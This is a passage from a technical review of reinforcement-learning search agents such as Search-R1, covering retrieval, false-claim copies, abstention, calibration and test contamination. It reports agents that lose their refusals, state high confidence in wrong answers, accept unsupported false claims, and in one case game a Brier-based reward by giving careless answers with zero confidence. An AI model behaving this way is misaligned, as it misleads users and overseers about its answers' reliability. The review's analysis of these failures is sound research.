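The exact-match column exaggerates in the other direction. Standard retrieval scored 13.9% here but averaged 32.0% on the same six sets in Jin and colleagues' experiments, probably because their prompt encouraged short answers more. The wording of answers can't account for 26 points of the difference between the methods they compared, but it may account for a good part of it, since Search-R1's lead over standard retrieval on these six sets is about 12 points by exact match and 4.2 by the lenient measure.

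Searching's contribution is much clearer when the test sets are separated by type. In each row below, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model writes the answers, and accuracy is scored leniently.

| Search method | Single-hop sets | Multi-hop sets |
|---|---|---|
| One search with the question | 63.7% | 33.2% |
| Repeated searching by prompting (IRCoT) | 64.4% | 38.7% |
| Search-R1 | 62.3% | 45.7% |
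| s3 | 67.3% | 44.8% |

On single-hop questions, Search-R1's passages are no more useful than those from a single search, but on multi-hop questions they raise the reader's score by 12.4 points more. Prompting an untrained model to search repeatedly achieves less than half of that gain, so training improved the searches as well as increasing their number. This is some of the best evidence that rewarding correct answers teaches an agent to search, because every row uses the same reader and the score doesn't depend on how an answer is worded.

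This holds only for the larger agent. The passages found by the 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 led to an average accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 48.5% for passages from a single search using the question as the query, and they also did worse on the multi-hop sets. Better evidence therefore doesn't explain why that agent's exact-match score was higher than standard retrieval's.

The search skill is also narrower than results on the general test sets suggest. On five sets of medical questions, the answering model's accuracy was 63.5% with Wikipedia passages found by the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1, compared with 65.3% with no passages and 68.3% with Wikipedia passages found by s3.

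Jiang and colleagues emphasise that s3 needed only 2,400 training questions, against 170,000 for Search-R1. This difference is less striking than it seems, because Jin and colleagues later found that a smaller agent got most of its improvement from the first thousand questions. Most of s3's lead over Search-R1 is also on single-hop questions, where s3 benefits from always using the question as its first query. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the multi-hop sets, Search-R1's passages were better (27.6% against 23.9%). But s3 does show that a searcher can improve a model's answers without further training of that model. Its passages also helped two answering models other than Qwen2.5-7B, including one from a different developer.

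### Failed searches under an outcome reward

A trained agent can find better evidence on average and still waste many of its searches. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter agents as Search-R1 was trained, with GRPO and an exact-match reward. They then checked the agents' traces for three kinds of failure: never searching, repeating a query word for word, and writing an invalid search, such as one with a broken tag or a blank query.

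At least one of these occurred in 23.4% of the smaller agent's traces. Wang and colleagues don't state the overall rate for the larger agent, but their other figures imply about 11%. They also measured recall, which is how often the retrieved text contains the reference answer.

| | 3B agent | 7B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in traces with a search failure | 43.2% | 37.4% |
| Recall in other traces | 64.5% | 67.9% |
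| Share of traces without the answer that contain a search failure | 33.3% | 19.6% |

The last row shows that when the smaller agent failed to retrieve the answer, two thirds of its traces had none of the three faults. For the larger agent, the figure is four fifths. Most unsuccessful searches were therefore well formed and not repeated. The agent searched for the wrong thing, the collection lacked the answer, or the search engine failed to return it.

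The difference in recall doesn't measure how much harm the faults do, because an agent is more likely to repeat a query when the question is hard, and those traces would probably have lower recall anyway. A trace without a search has zero recall by definition, but skipping the search is reasonable when the model knows the answer. Wang and colleagues report an even larger gap in exact match for the smaller agent, 19.8% against 52.0%. However, weighting those two figures by the stated rate gives an average of 44.5%, well above the 36.0% they report for that agent overall, whereas the recall figures are consistent with the overall recall.

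They argue that an exact-match reward fails to teach good searching, but they don't give the failure rate before training, which they would need to show this. The model may have repeated itself or produced malformed tags more often then, in which case the reward reduced these faults without removing them.

Their own method, DeSA, trains the agent first to find evidence and then to use it. In the first stage, the agent earns a reward of 1 if the retrieved text contains a reference answer, regardless of its final answer. In the second stage, it earns the usual exact-match reward. The results for the smaller agent show what each stage contributes.

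| 3B agent | Traces with a search failure | Recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match reward only | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| DeSA after the first stage | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| DeSA after the second stage | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

After the first stage, the agent finds the answer more often than the agent trained only on exact match, but its score is 6.8 points lower, so retrieving text that contains the answer is evidently not enough to score well. The second stage then adds 11.1 points of exact match while recall rises by only 1.9, so most of that gain must come from extracting answers or phrasing them. Exact match doesn't distinguish better extraction from better phrasing, but the s3 results suggest phrasing matters a great deal.

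The second stage also halved the rate of search failures, although it rewarded only the final answer. This counts against Wang and colleagues' argument, because it shows that an outcome reward can improve searching, at least in an agent that already searches fairly well. A weak starting model may not produce enough successful searches for the reward to reinforce, which would also explain why the format reward helped Jin and colleagues' smallest agent so much.

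Separating the stages helps modestly overall. Averaged over the seven test sets, exact match rose from 0.336 to 0.363 for the smaller agent and from 0.396 to 0.418 for the larger. Bamboogle accounts for about three fifths of the smaller agent's gain. A single stage that rewarded recall and exact match equally reached 0.350, about halfway between the smaller agent's two scores. Penalising repeated and invalid queries in the first stage lowered the final score to 0.347. Wang and colleagues found that the penalty made the agent's behaviour more stable but seemed to limit how much it retrieved.

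Training too long with a reward for recall can also make answers less accurate. In DeSA's first stage, exact match peaked after about 50 steps and then dropped sharply while recall kept rising, because the agent was learning to retrieve at the expense of answering. Wang and colleagues therefore switch to the second stage just before the drop. This helps explain why DeSA succeeded where Jin and colleagues' retrieval bonus mostly lowered scores. That bonus was part of ordinary training, whereas DeSA finishes with a stage that rewards only answers.

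Better searching did not make DeSA's traces more faithful. *Beyond Correctness* found that DeSA's thoughts use the retrieved passages far less often than Search-R1's do. An agent can learn to retrieve the answer without learning to write about it in the next thought.

### Copies of a false claim

Recall counts a search as successful if the right name appears anywhere in the results. On the open web, a wrong name may appear more often than the right one, and an agent then has to decide which pages to believe. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tests this situation by adding false passages to the 2018 Wikipedia collection that Search-R1 uses.

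The experiment used 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, each with a primary source, the passage that states the answer. A language model wrote a short passage asserting a plausible wrong answer without support, then paraphrased it up to eight times. The primary source stayed in the collection. In a parallel condition, the same passages asserted the right answer, with only the name changed, so an agent couldn't recognise the false ones by their style. A simple word-based classifier separated true from false copies only a little better than chance.

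The main measure is how often an agent that answered a question correctly with the ordinary collection switched to the false answer after the copies were added. Search-R1 switched in 48% of cases with one copy and 66% with eight. The model it was trained from switched in 61% with eight. When Yang and colleagues trained the same starting model themselves with an exact-match reward, the rate was between 63% and 69%.

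They conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies the problem, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The two agents initially answered different sets of questions correctly, about 200 for the starting model and 300 for Search-R1, and with samples of that size a five-point difference could be due to chance. The starting model was also allowed to abstain, which Search-R1's usual prompt doesn't permit, but the gap was similar (66% against 60%) in a slightly different setup where both could abstain. It is safer to say that training did not improve resistance to false copies, although it made the agent more accurate on the ordinary collection.

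Searching improved, although that failure makes the improvement hard to see. The next table compares the starting model with the agent that Yang and colleagues trained. Each was tested on questions it had answered correctly before, with eight false copies in the collection. The last row follows from the other three.

| | Starting model | After exact-match training |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the primary source | 20.1% | 31.2% |
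| Adopted the false answer after retrieving the source | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| Adopted the false answer without retrieving the source | 69.7% | 81.9% |
| Adopted the false answer overall | 62% | 67% |

The trained agent found the primary source 1.5 times as often as the starting model. Over all the questions, including those the agents had previously got wrong, the trained agent found it 15.9% of the time and the starting model 7.1%. If nothing else had changed, finding the source more often would have reduced the overall rate of false answers from 62% to about 58%. Instead, the rate rose to 67% because the trained agent gave false answers more often when it missed the source, probably because training had also made it much less likely to abstain. When it did find the source, it used it about as well as the starting model did.

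Both agents were much less likely to adopt the false answer when they had retrieved the source. In those cases they adopted it about a third of the time with eight copies, about the same as with one. Yang and colleagues infer that the agents fail at finding the evidence, not at weighing it. The copies fill the top search results, and the agent stops when it sees an answer. Search-R1 made 2.49 searches per question with the ordinary collection and about 1.9 with eight copies, whether the copies were true or false.

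The inference is reasonable, but the comparison isn't controlled. Agents probably retrieve the source more often when the question is easier or the false passages rank lower, and the same factors may make the false answer easier to resist. The figure for the starting model also comes from only about 40 questions. A direct test would give the agent the source on randomly chosen questions. Even when the agent has the primary source, it still believes the unsupported copies a third of the time, so it isn't weighing evidence well.

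Searching more helps somewhat. When Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to continue for at least three turns, it made 3.18 searches per question and adopted the false answer in 55.5% of cases. Many of the extra searches presumably returned more copies. On these multi-hop questions, the agent needs to search for the intermediate person or thing that leads to the primary source, rather than for the question as a whole.

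These agents readily accept a bare assertion. Adding eight true copies raised their accuracy from between 17% and 26% to between 48% and 57%, even though the copies added no support for the answer. In the collection the agents trained on, a passage that states an answer is usually right, so the reward gave them no incentive to check where a claim came from. On a benchmark built from the same collection, accepting unsupported claims would count as good use of evidence.

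### Hiding the evidence from the next step

These experiments all examine what an agent retrieves or what it answers, which doesn't show whether a particular passage influenced the steps in between. In the trace about the first Nobel Prize in Physics, for example, "Röntgen" could have come from the search results or from memory. Guo and colleagues test for this influence by taking the thought and query that an agent wrote after a search and measuring the probability the model assigns to that text with and without access to the search results.

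To remove access, they leave the passages in place but block attention to them. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text when it predicts the next word. Everything else stays the same, including the question, the earlier turns and the length of the text. If a is the agent's next thought and query, m its length in tokens, h the trace up to the search and E the passages it returned, the score is

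s = (1/m) × [log P(a | h, E visible) − log P(a | h, E hidden)].

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the passages visible and −1.3 with them hidden. The score is the difference, 0.8, so the passages made each token about 2.2 times as probable on average (geometric mean). A score near zero means the agent would have been about as likely to write the same text without the passages, as you would expect for a stock sentence such as "I need to find out who won". A negative score means the passages made the text less likely.

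This is closer to a causal test than a judge's opinion of the trace, because it measures the effect of changing one thing. The result depends on whether a passage made a difference, not on whether the agent mentioned it. The test could settle some of the doubts about low faithfulness scores.

But a passage can influence an agent even if the agent uses it badly. An agent that misreads a passage, or follows one about the wrong Martín Ramírez, also gets a positive score. So does an agent that already believed the answer and writes that the results confirm it, because that sentence depends on the results even if the belief doesn't. Before division by length, the average score over everything the model might write can't be negative, because it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the model's predictions with and without the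 passages. A positive average therefore shows only that the passages had some effect, and the size of the score matters more than its sign.

The test also covers only part of the trace. It hides only the latest set of passages, so an agent gets no credit for drawing on an earlier search. Once the agent has copied a name from the passages into its thought, the rest of the thought and the query can depend on that copy. The copy stays visible when the passages are hidden, which lowers the score. Guo and colleagues define the score for thoughts and queries but not the final answer, so it wouldn't show directly whether the name "Röntgen" came from the results.

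Guo and colleagues designed the score as a training reward. In their main comparisons between agents, they used labels that a language model helped to assign, rather than hiding passages, to measure how often agents use supporting evidence. Applying the masking test to the same model before and after outcome-only training would show whether its steps had come to depend more or less on what it retrieves. Extending the test to the final answer would show whether the answer, which earns the reward, had changed in the same way.

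## Whether trained agents know when to answer

Two studies seem to disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches search agents not to answer when they lack evidence. Using SeekBench, Shao and colleagues found that the untrained model answered without ever finding good evidence in 63.1% of its traces, compared with 35.3% for trained agents. Yang and colleagues asked agents questions after deleting the supporting passages from the search collection. The starting model declined to answer 47% of these questions, but only 3% to 14% after training with Search-R1's method.

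Both results can be true because they concern different behaviour. SeekBench measures whether an agent has good evidence by the time it answers. Yang and colleagues measure abstention, an explicit refusal to answer. An agent that uses up its searches without answering looks restrained in SeekBench, even though it never explicitly refused to answer. Other researchers have studied stated confidence, where the agent answers and says how likely it thinks its answer is to be right.

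### SeekBench's calibration error

SeekBench compares each agent with an ideal one that answers when the evidence is good (an evidence state of 2) and keeps searching when it is not. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the shares of an agent's turns with poor, partial and good evidence, and a₀, a₁ and a₂ the shares of those turns in which it answers. The calibration error is

CE = p₀a₀ + p₁a₁ + p₂(1 − a₂).

The first two terms count answers given too early, and the last counts turns when the agent had good evidence but didn't answer. The two percentages in the table are shares of traces, while the calibration error is based on turns.

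| System | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but never answered | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, without examples | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Untrained model, with examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |

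The last column gives little support to Shao and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning improves calibration. All six systems score within 0.027 of each other, and Search-R1 does slightly worse than the untrained model with examples.

The calibration error is also a poor measure, because an agent can lower it by never answering. Suppose an agent has poor evidence on 50% of its turns, partial evidence on 20% and good evidence on 30%, and answers on 10%, 10% and 20% of these turns, respectively. Its error is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.24 = 0.31. An agent with the same evidence that never answers has an error of 0.30. Answering lowers the error only if the agent gives more answers with good evidence than without it. Here, it answers with good evidence on 6% of all turns and without it on 7%.

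Better searching can make the score worse. If the same agent had good evidence on 50% of its turns and poor evidence on 30%, and its answer rates stayed the same, its error would rise to 0.45.

The ideal is doubtful for multi-hop questions because SeekBench can rate the evidence as good after only the first step. Answering at that point would be a mistake, but the formula counts another search as excessive caution. This may be one reason trained agents seem so cautious. ASearcher and DeepResearcher answer on 19% to 21% of turns with good evidence, and Search-R1 on only 8.5%.

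The way SeekBench divides traces into turns may also lower these rates. Search results arrive at the end of a turn, so the agent can't answer until the next one. Suppose an agent searches once, finds good evidence and answers on the next turn. If both turns count as having good evidence, it has answered on only half of them and its error is 0.5, even though it answered as soon as it could. If each turn is rated by the evidence available when it begins, the error is zero. The published definitions don't specify which rule applies.

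### Better searching or more restraint

The fall from 63.1% to 35.3% is larger and easier to interpret, but better searching could produce it even if the agent showed no more restraint in answering. An agent that always answers will do so without good evidence whenever it finds none. If training raised the share of traces with good evidence from 37% to 65%, that agent's rate of answering without good evidence would fall from 63% to 35%. The experiments with exchanged traces showed that three of the four trained agents collect better evidence than the untrained model, so some of the fall probably comes from better searching.

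Shao and colleagues also report that trained agents answered too early in 76.5% of traces, and they don't reconcile this with the 35.3% figure. The two figures would be consistent if 76.5% were the share among only the traces that never reached good evidence, which would then make up about 46% of all traces.

They also see restraint in the fact that trained agents answer on a smaller share of their turns, whatever the evidence. But each trace contains at most one answer, so an agent that searches more will answer on a smaller share of its turns even if it always answers in the end. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the untrained model made 1.22 searches per question and Search-R1 made 2.56. If both had answered every question, the untrained model would have answered on 45% of its turns and Search-R1 on 28%.

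### Refusals and exhausted search limits

Search-R1 found good evidence but never answered in 18.7% of its traces, which better searching can't explain. Shao and colleagues see this as caution and credit the agent with "exceptional calibration awareness", but they don't report whether these traces ended in a refusal or at the search limit.

Evidence from Yang and colleagues suggests that the search limit explains why agents sometimes give no answer. When they ran Search-R1 with its own prompt on questions with deleted evidence, it refused only 0.2% of them, even though they counted ordinary phrases such as "I do not know" as refusals. In one of their traces, Search-R1 was asked where the composer of the song "A House Is Not a Motel" died. It identified the composer as Arthur Lee, but its next search returned a British politician of the same name. It tried two more queries that overlapped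 with the earlier ones, reached the limit of four searches and gave no answer.

Yang and colleagues also examined an agent that Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained specifically to abstain (*To Answer or to Abstain*, 2026). On 507 questions with deleted evidence and a limit of four searches, 59.6% of its traces ended when it requested a fifth search, 13.6% ended when a turn grew too long, and 26.8% ended in a wrong answer. None ended in a refusal, but under SeekBench's standard the first two groups, nearly three quarters of the traces, count as holding back.

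Search-R1's unanswered traces in SeekBench are therefore more likely to be unfinished searches than decisions not to answer. Checking how each trace ended would show which they are.

### Abstention when the evidence is missing

For their deletion test, Yang and colleagues removed the passage that states the answer. They then searched for other passages that revealed the answer and removed those too, for up to four rounds. They discarded any question for which they couldn't remove every such passage. They told the agent in the prompt that it could abstain.

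The 7-billion-parameter model lost most of its refusals within 100 training steps in all three runs. A 3-billion-parameter model's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.2%. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different developer, rarely refused to begin with, and its rate fell from 5.0% to 2.8%.

The published Search-R1 agent almost never refused with its own prompt, which doesn't mention refusing, but it refused 36.6% of the questions with a prompt that does. This is probably because it rarely refused during training, so the reward had few refusals to discourage. The agents that Yang and colleagues trained, by contrast, could refuse from the start and learned not to. An exact-match reward seems to suppress the refusals a model tries in training, without necessarily removing its ability to refuse when a new prompt mentions refusing.

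However, a model can refuse often without judging well when to refuse. Every model in the test refused only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was deleted than when it was present. The starting model refused 47% of the questions with deleted evidence, so it must have refused around 40% of the same questions when the answer was available. Training removed a tendency to refuse that was only loosely related to the evidence.

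Weak searching partly explains that small difference. A perfectly calibrated agent should refuse when it fails to find a passage, even if the passage exists. If it refused exactly when it hadn't found the source, the difference would equal the share of questions for which it found the source in the ordinary collection. The starting model answered only 17% to 19% of these questions correctly with that collection, so it probably missed the source often.

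Results on the seven standard test sets suggest that Search-R1 is more likely to refuse questions it would get wrong. With its own prompt, it answers nearly every question and scores 38.4% by exact match. With the prompt that permits refusal, it gets 34.3% of all questions right, and its precision, the share of given answers that are right, is 44.0%, so it answered about 78% of the questions. Random refusals would have left precision unchanged and lowered the share of all questions answered correctly to about 30%. Search-R1 would have got only about a fifth of the refused questions right, though this estimate is approximate because the change of prompt may also have changed its answers.

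Scores that combine both situations are harder to exploit than SeekBench's. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested general tool-using agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that an agent should go ahead with one but not the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%. The tasks include work such as managing files and bookings, so the result provides little evidence about search agents, but the same scoring would work for questions tested with their evidence intact and with it deleted.

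### The price of a wrong answer

The loss of refusals follows from the reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. If the agent's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)λ = p(1 + λ) − λ.

This is more than zero only if

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the agent should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With λ = 9, it needs to be at least 90% sure. Exact match corresponds to λ = 0, which sets the threshold at zero, so an unsure agent does better to guess than to abstain.

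Yang and colleagues' own training method, EchoSpec, sets λ at 0.1, which gives a threshold of only 9%. But an agent that answers correctly without having retrieved the source earns 0.25 instead of 1, which raises the threshold for such answers to 0.1/0.35, or 29%. Some of the training questions also have deleted evidence, and refusing those earns the full reward of 1. An agent that hasn't found the source can't be sure whether it was deleted, and even a correct answer would earn only 0.25, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of deletion is above 25%.

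These rules describe what the reward favours, but as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, they don't guarantee that an agent can estimate its chance of being right.

In their experiments, the penalty mattered less than including questions for which refusing was the correct response. In a simplified version of the method, agents trained with no penalty refused 31.3% of the questions whose evidence had been deleted. Raising the penalty λ to 0.2 increased this to 44.9%, while accuracy with the ordinary collection fell from 24.7% to 20.9%.

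The full method also trains the agent to imitate careful searches before reinforcement learning. The table shows how often agents refused to answer when the prompt allowed it.

| Agent | Evidence deleted | Evidence present | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 36.6% | 30.2% | 6.4 |
| EchoSpec, Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 27.8% | 9.8 |
| EchoSpec, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% | 25.0% | 27.5 |

The Llama agent is much better than the others at judging when to answer, although that result comes from a single training run. The Qwen agent's refusals on the standard test sets were also sensible. It answered 74.2% of those questions, and Search-R1 got 77.9% of the remaining ones wrong.

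### How GRPO can cancel the penalty

Setting the right value of λ isn't enough if the training algorithm removes it, as GRPO can when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Consider a group of G traces for one question in which k traces refuse, the rest are wrong and none is right. The mean reward is −λ(G − k)/G, and the standard deviation is λ√(k(G − k))/G. Both are proportional to λ, so it cancels from the advantages:

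refusal: +√((G − k)/k)

wrong answer: −√(k/(G − k)).

The size of the penalty λ does not change its effect on a group with one refusal and four wrong answers. The refusal gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5, whether λ is 0.001 or 100.

The size of the penalty cancels out completely only when no trace in the group is right. If one trace is right, one refuses and three are wrong, with λ = 0.1, the refusal gets an advantage of about −0.3, which discourages refusing. But on hard questions most groups may contain no right answer, and there even a mild penalty pushes the agent strongly towards refusing. When Yang and colleagues trained with standard GRPO and λ = 0.1, the refusal rate on answerable questions rose to between 61% and 79% within 50 steps.

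The fix was to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the example with four wrong answers and λ = 0.1, the refusal then gets +0.08 and each wrong answer gets −0.02. Both values grow in proportion to λ.

### Paying the agent to abstain

Zhang and colleagues reward refusals instead of penalising wrong answers. A right answer gets 1, a refusal gets r, and a wrong answer gets 0, so an agent should answer when its chance of being right is above r. This is equivalent to the penalty scheme with r = λ/(1 + λ). Adding a constant to every reward and multiplying them all by the same positive number turns one scheme into the other, and neither step changes GRPO's advantages.

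The same cancellation probably explains their most striking failure. When they trained the model from scratch with r fixed at 0.05, it refused 99.9% of questions and got none right. In theory, that reward should favour refusing only when the chance of being right is below 5%. But an untrained agent often produces groups without a right answer, and in those groups any positive reward for refusing has its full effect. When they started from a model that had first learned to imitate successful searches and set r to 0.2, it refused only 23.9% of questions.

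Their own method adjusts the reward to the question. Before training, they estimate how often an agent that never abstains gets each question right. With p as that estimate, raised to 0.05 if it is lower, the basic reward for refusing is

r = 1 − p^γ,

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns 0.45 on a question the agent gets right 5% of the time and 0.13 on one it gets right half the time. If the agent refuses more often overall than these estimates predict, the reward falls and can become negative. This correction may do much of the work, because in a group without a right answer the sign of the reward matters but its size doesn't.

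Under this method, an agent that has already searched needs a 45% chance of being right to justify answering the harder of those two questions, but only a 13% chance for the easier one. The two thresholds should be equal if a wrong answer does the same harm in both cases.

The table shows results on three multi-hop test sets for agents that began with imitation training. A language model judged the answers. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and refusals.

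| Reward for refusing | Right | Wrong | Refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Adjusted to the question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 75.0% |

With the adjusted reward, the agent refused 18 more questions in every hundred. It gave 15.7 fewer wrong answers and 2.3 fewer right ones, so only about one in eight of the extra refusals replaced a right answer. Random refusals would have replaced a right answer more than half the time. The agent had evidently learned something about when it was likely to be wrong.

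Which agent is best depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If each wrong answer cancels λ right ones, the adjusted reward beats no reward once λ is above about 0.15, and the fixed reward of 0.6 beats the adjusted one once λ is above about 0.66. Zhang and colleagues prefer the adjusted reward because it has the highest RA-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of all questions answered correctly. For a user who considers a wrong answer as bad as a right one is good (λ = 1), the more cautious agent, trained with the fixed reward, would be better.

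Yang and colleagues' retest raises doubts about how well this training carries over. The published agent refused no more than 1.1% of questions on any standard test set, far below the 19.2% that Zhang and colleagues report. The search limit may explain the gap, since Zhang and colleagues allowed 20 turns and the retest allowed four searches, although the agent still refused only about 0.5% of the questions with deleted evidence when the limit was eight. Yang and colleagues may also have missed some refusals. In their prompt, Zhang and colleagues instruct the agent to write "not enough information", which isn't among the phrases that Yang and colleagues list as examples of what they counted. Missed refusals could make up at most 26.8% of traces, the share classified as wrong answers.

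### Confidence in wrong answers

An agent that always answers could still be useful if it warned the reader about doubtful answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked a 3-billion-parameter model how confident it was in its answers under three conditions: without search, with search but no further training, and after training with Search-R1's method. They compared its average confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

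| Condition | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Confidence when wrong | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 15.5% | 87.9% | 18.7% | 85.9% |
| Search, untrained | 34.3% | 90.1% | 22.4% | 91.1% |
| Search, trained | 43.1% | 94.8% | 27.4% | 96.7% |

The model was overconfident from the start, became more overconfident when it could search, and even more so after training. The questions were the same throughout, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

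Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. When the same model solved mathematics problems with a tool for running code, its confidence in wrong answers fell from 96.8% without the tool to 86.8% after training on one set of competition problems. Xuan and colleagues suggest that code often fails with an error message, whereas a search engine nearly always returns something. The agent may then treat having searched as a reason to trust its answer. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in their questions and training methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the tool.

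### Training for calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, include confidence in the reward. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

The second part is the Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts. A wrong answer given with full confidence earns −1, and the same answer given with no confidence earns 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states q = p, and it then equals

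p − p(1 − p) = p².

If the model states the true probability p that its answer is right, its expected reward increases with p. Damani and colleagues prove that the model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

They tested this on HotpotQA questions and supplied the passages, so the model didn't have to search. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the passages needed for the answer. To calculate expected calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They also measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

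| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Trained on correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Trained on correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

Training on correctness alone reduced the calibration error without making the model any better at judging whether its answers were right. The scores match those of a model that reports 100% confidence in every answer. The trained model was right more often, which brought its accuracy closer to its stated confidence, but that confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On six other test sets, where accuracy hardly changed, the same training raised the average calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46. Adding confidence to the reward lowered it to 0.21. The model trained only on correctness was never trained to state its confidence, which may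 exaggerate the difference between the two methods.

Xuan and colleagues applied the idea to search agents trained with Search-R1's method. Their results for the 3-billion-parameter agent on Natural Questions show that the idea doesn't transfer smoothly.

| Reward | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Search-R1 reward | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Correctness and full Brier score | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
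| Correctness and one third of the Brier score | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Separate scales for right and wrong answers | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

With the full Brier score, the agent became well calibrated but lost almost half of its right answers. One possible reason is that the average reward follows the formula p². On a hard question, raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the average reward, compared with 0.10 under a plain correctness reward, so an agent gains little by searching harder. It can instead safely write any answer and state zero confidence. An agent can therefore have a very low calibration error even if it has mostly stopped trying to find right answers, much as SeekBench's measure can favour one that never answers.

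The last reward in the table prevents this by giving every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. Confidence changes the reward only within those ranges. Accuracy recovered fully, but the calibration error stayed at 0.303.

Well-calibrated confidence would be more flexible than trained abstention, because each reader could apply the threshold λ/(1 + λ) with their own value of λ. A reader who considers a wrong answer as bad as a right one is good would ignore any answer with a stated confidence below 50%. Damani and colleagues' model is nearly calibrated well enough for this on HotpotQA questions with the passages supplied. The search agent is not, because its stated confidence is off by 30 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.303).

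## How memorised and ambiguous test questions affect the scores

The scores compared so far don't always show whether an agent did the work a question calls for. A model may have memorised the answer, in which case getting it right reveals little about how well the model searches. Or a question may have several defensible answers, and the agent loses credit for giving one that the benchmark doesn't list.

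### Four ways to bypass the search

The table lists the ways an agent can reach a correct answer without doing the intended searches, and shows whether each could affect Search-R1's tests on the 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| Route | What happens | Possible for Search-R1? |
|---|---|---|
| Test question in the pretraining data | The model has seen the benchmark's question with its answer | Yes |
| Known fact | The model learned the fact from ordinary text | Yes |
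| Near-copy in the reinforcement learning questions | A training question asks the same thing in other words | Yes, mainly on Natural Questions and HotpotQA |
| Answer key found by searching | A search returns a page with the test question and its answer | Very unlikely |

All of these except the known fact are forms of contamination. Test designers can't keep a model from learning some of the facts they might ask about, but a question doesn't measure searching if the model already knows the answer. *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* (2026), a doctoral thesis, treats leaks through pretraining and leaks through retrieval as separate threats to a test. They also need separate remedies, because removing a page from the search collection doesn't remove what the model has memorised.

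Search-R1's starting model, Qwen2.5, came out in 2024, after all seven test sets were public, so its training text may include copies of the questions. Outsiders can't check because its developers haven't published that text. The 2018 Wikipedia articles that Search-R1 searches don't reproduce the benchmarks' answer keys. They do include the passages that annotators used to write many of the questions, but the model is supposed to find those passages.

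Near-copies are most likely on Natural Questions, because people type the same question into Google in many different wordings. If Search-R1 had learned answers from such copies, it should do unusually well on that set under any scoring method. *A2SEARCH* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 and several untrained methods with the same search tool, and scored their answers both by exact match and with a judge model. On Natural Questions, Search-R1 beat standard retrieval by 9.0 points on exact match but trailed it by 1.3 points on the judge model's scores. It had apparently learned how to phrase answers to these questions rather than the answers themselves.

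Search-R1 shows no special advantage on HotpotQA, the other source of its training questions, either. The judge scored it 8.6 points above standard retrieval there, a smaller lead than on the three multi-hop sets it hadn't trained on (10.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 14.3 on MuSiQue and 16.8 on Bamboogle). In Jin and colleagues' follow-up study, a smaller agent made most of its improvement with a thousand training questions, too few to include copies of many test questions. Near-copies probably account for little of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

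### How much a model can answer from memory

Memorised answers are a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues also had the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answer the questions without search. The table shows their estimates of how often at least one of three attempts at a question was right.

| Test set | By exact match | By judge model |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 47.5% | 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 16.7% | 41.7% |
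| HotpotQA | 21.1% | 35.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| Bamboogle | 12.0% | 25.9% |
| PopQA | 17.1% | 24.2% |
| MuSiQue | 4.9% | 16.4% |

According to the judge, the model can answer about a third of the questions on an average test set without looking anything up.

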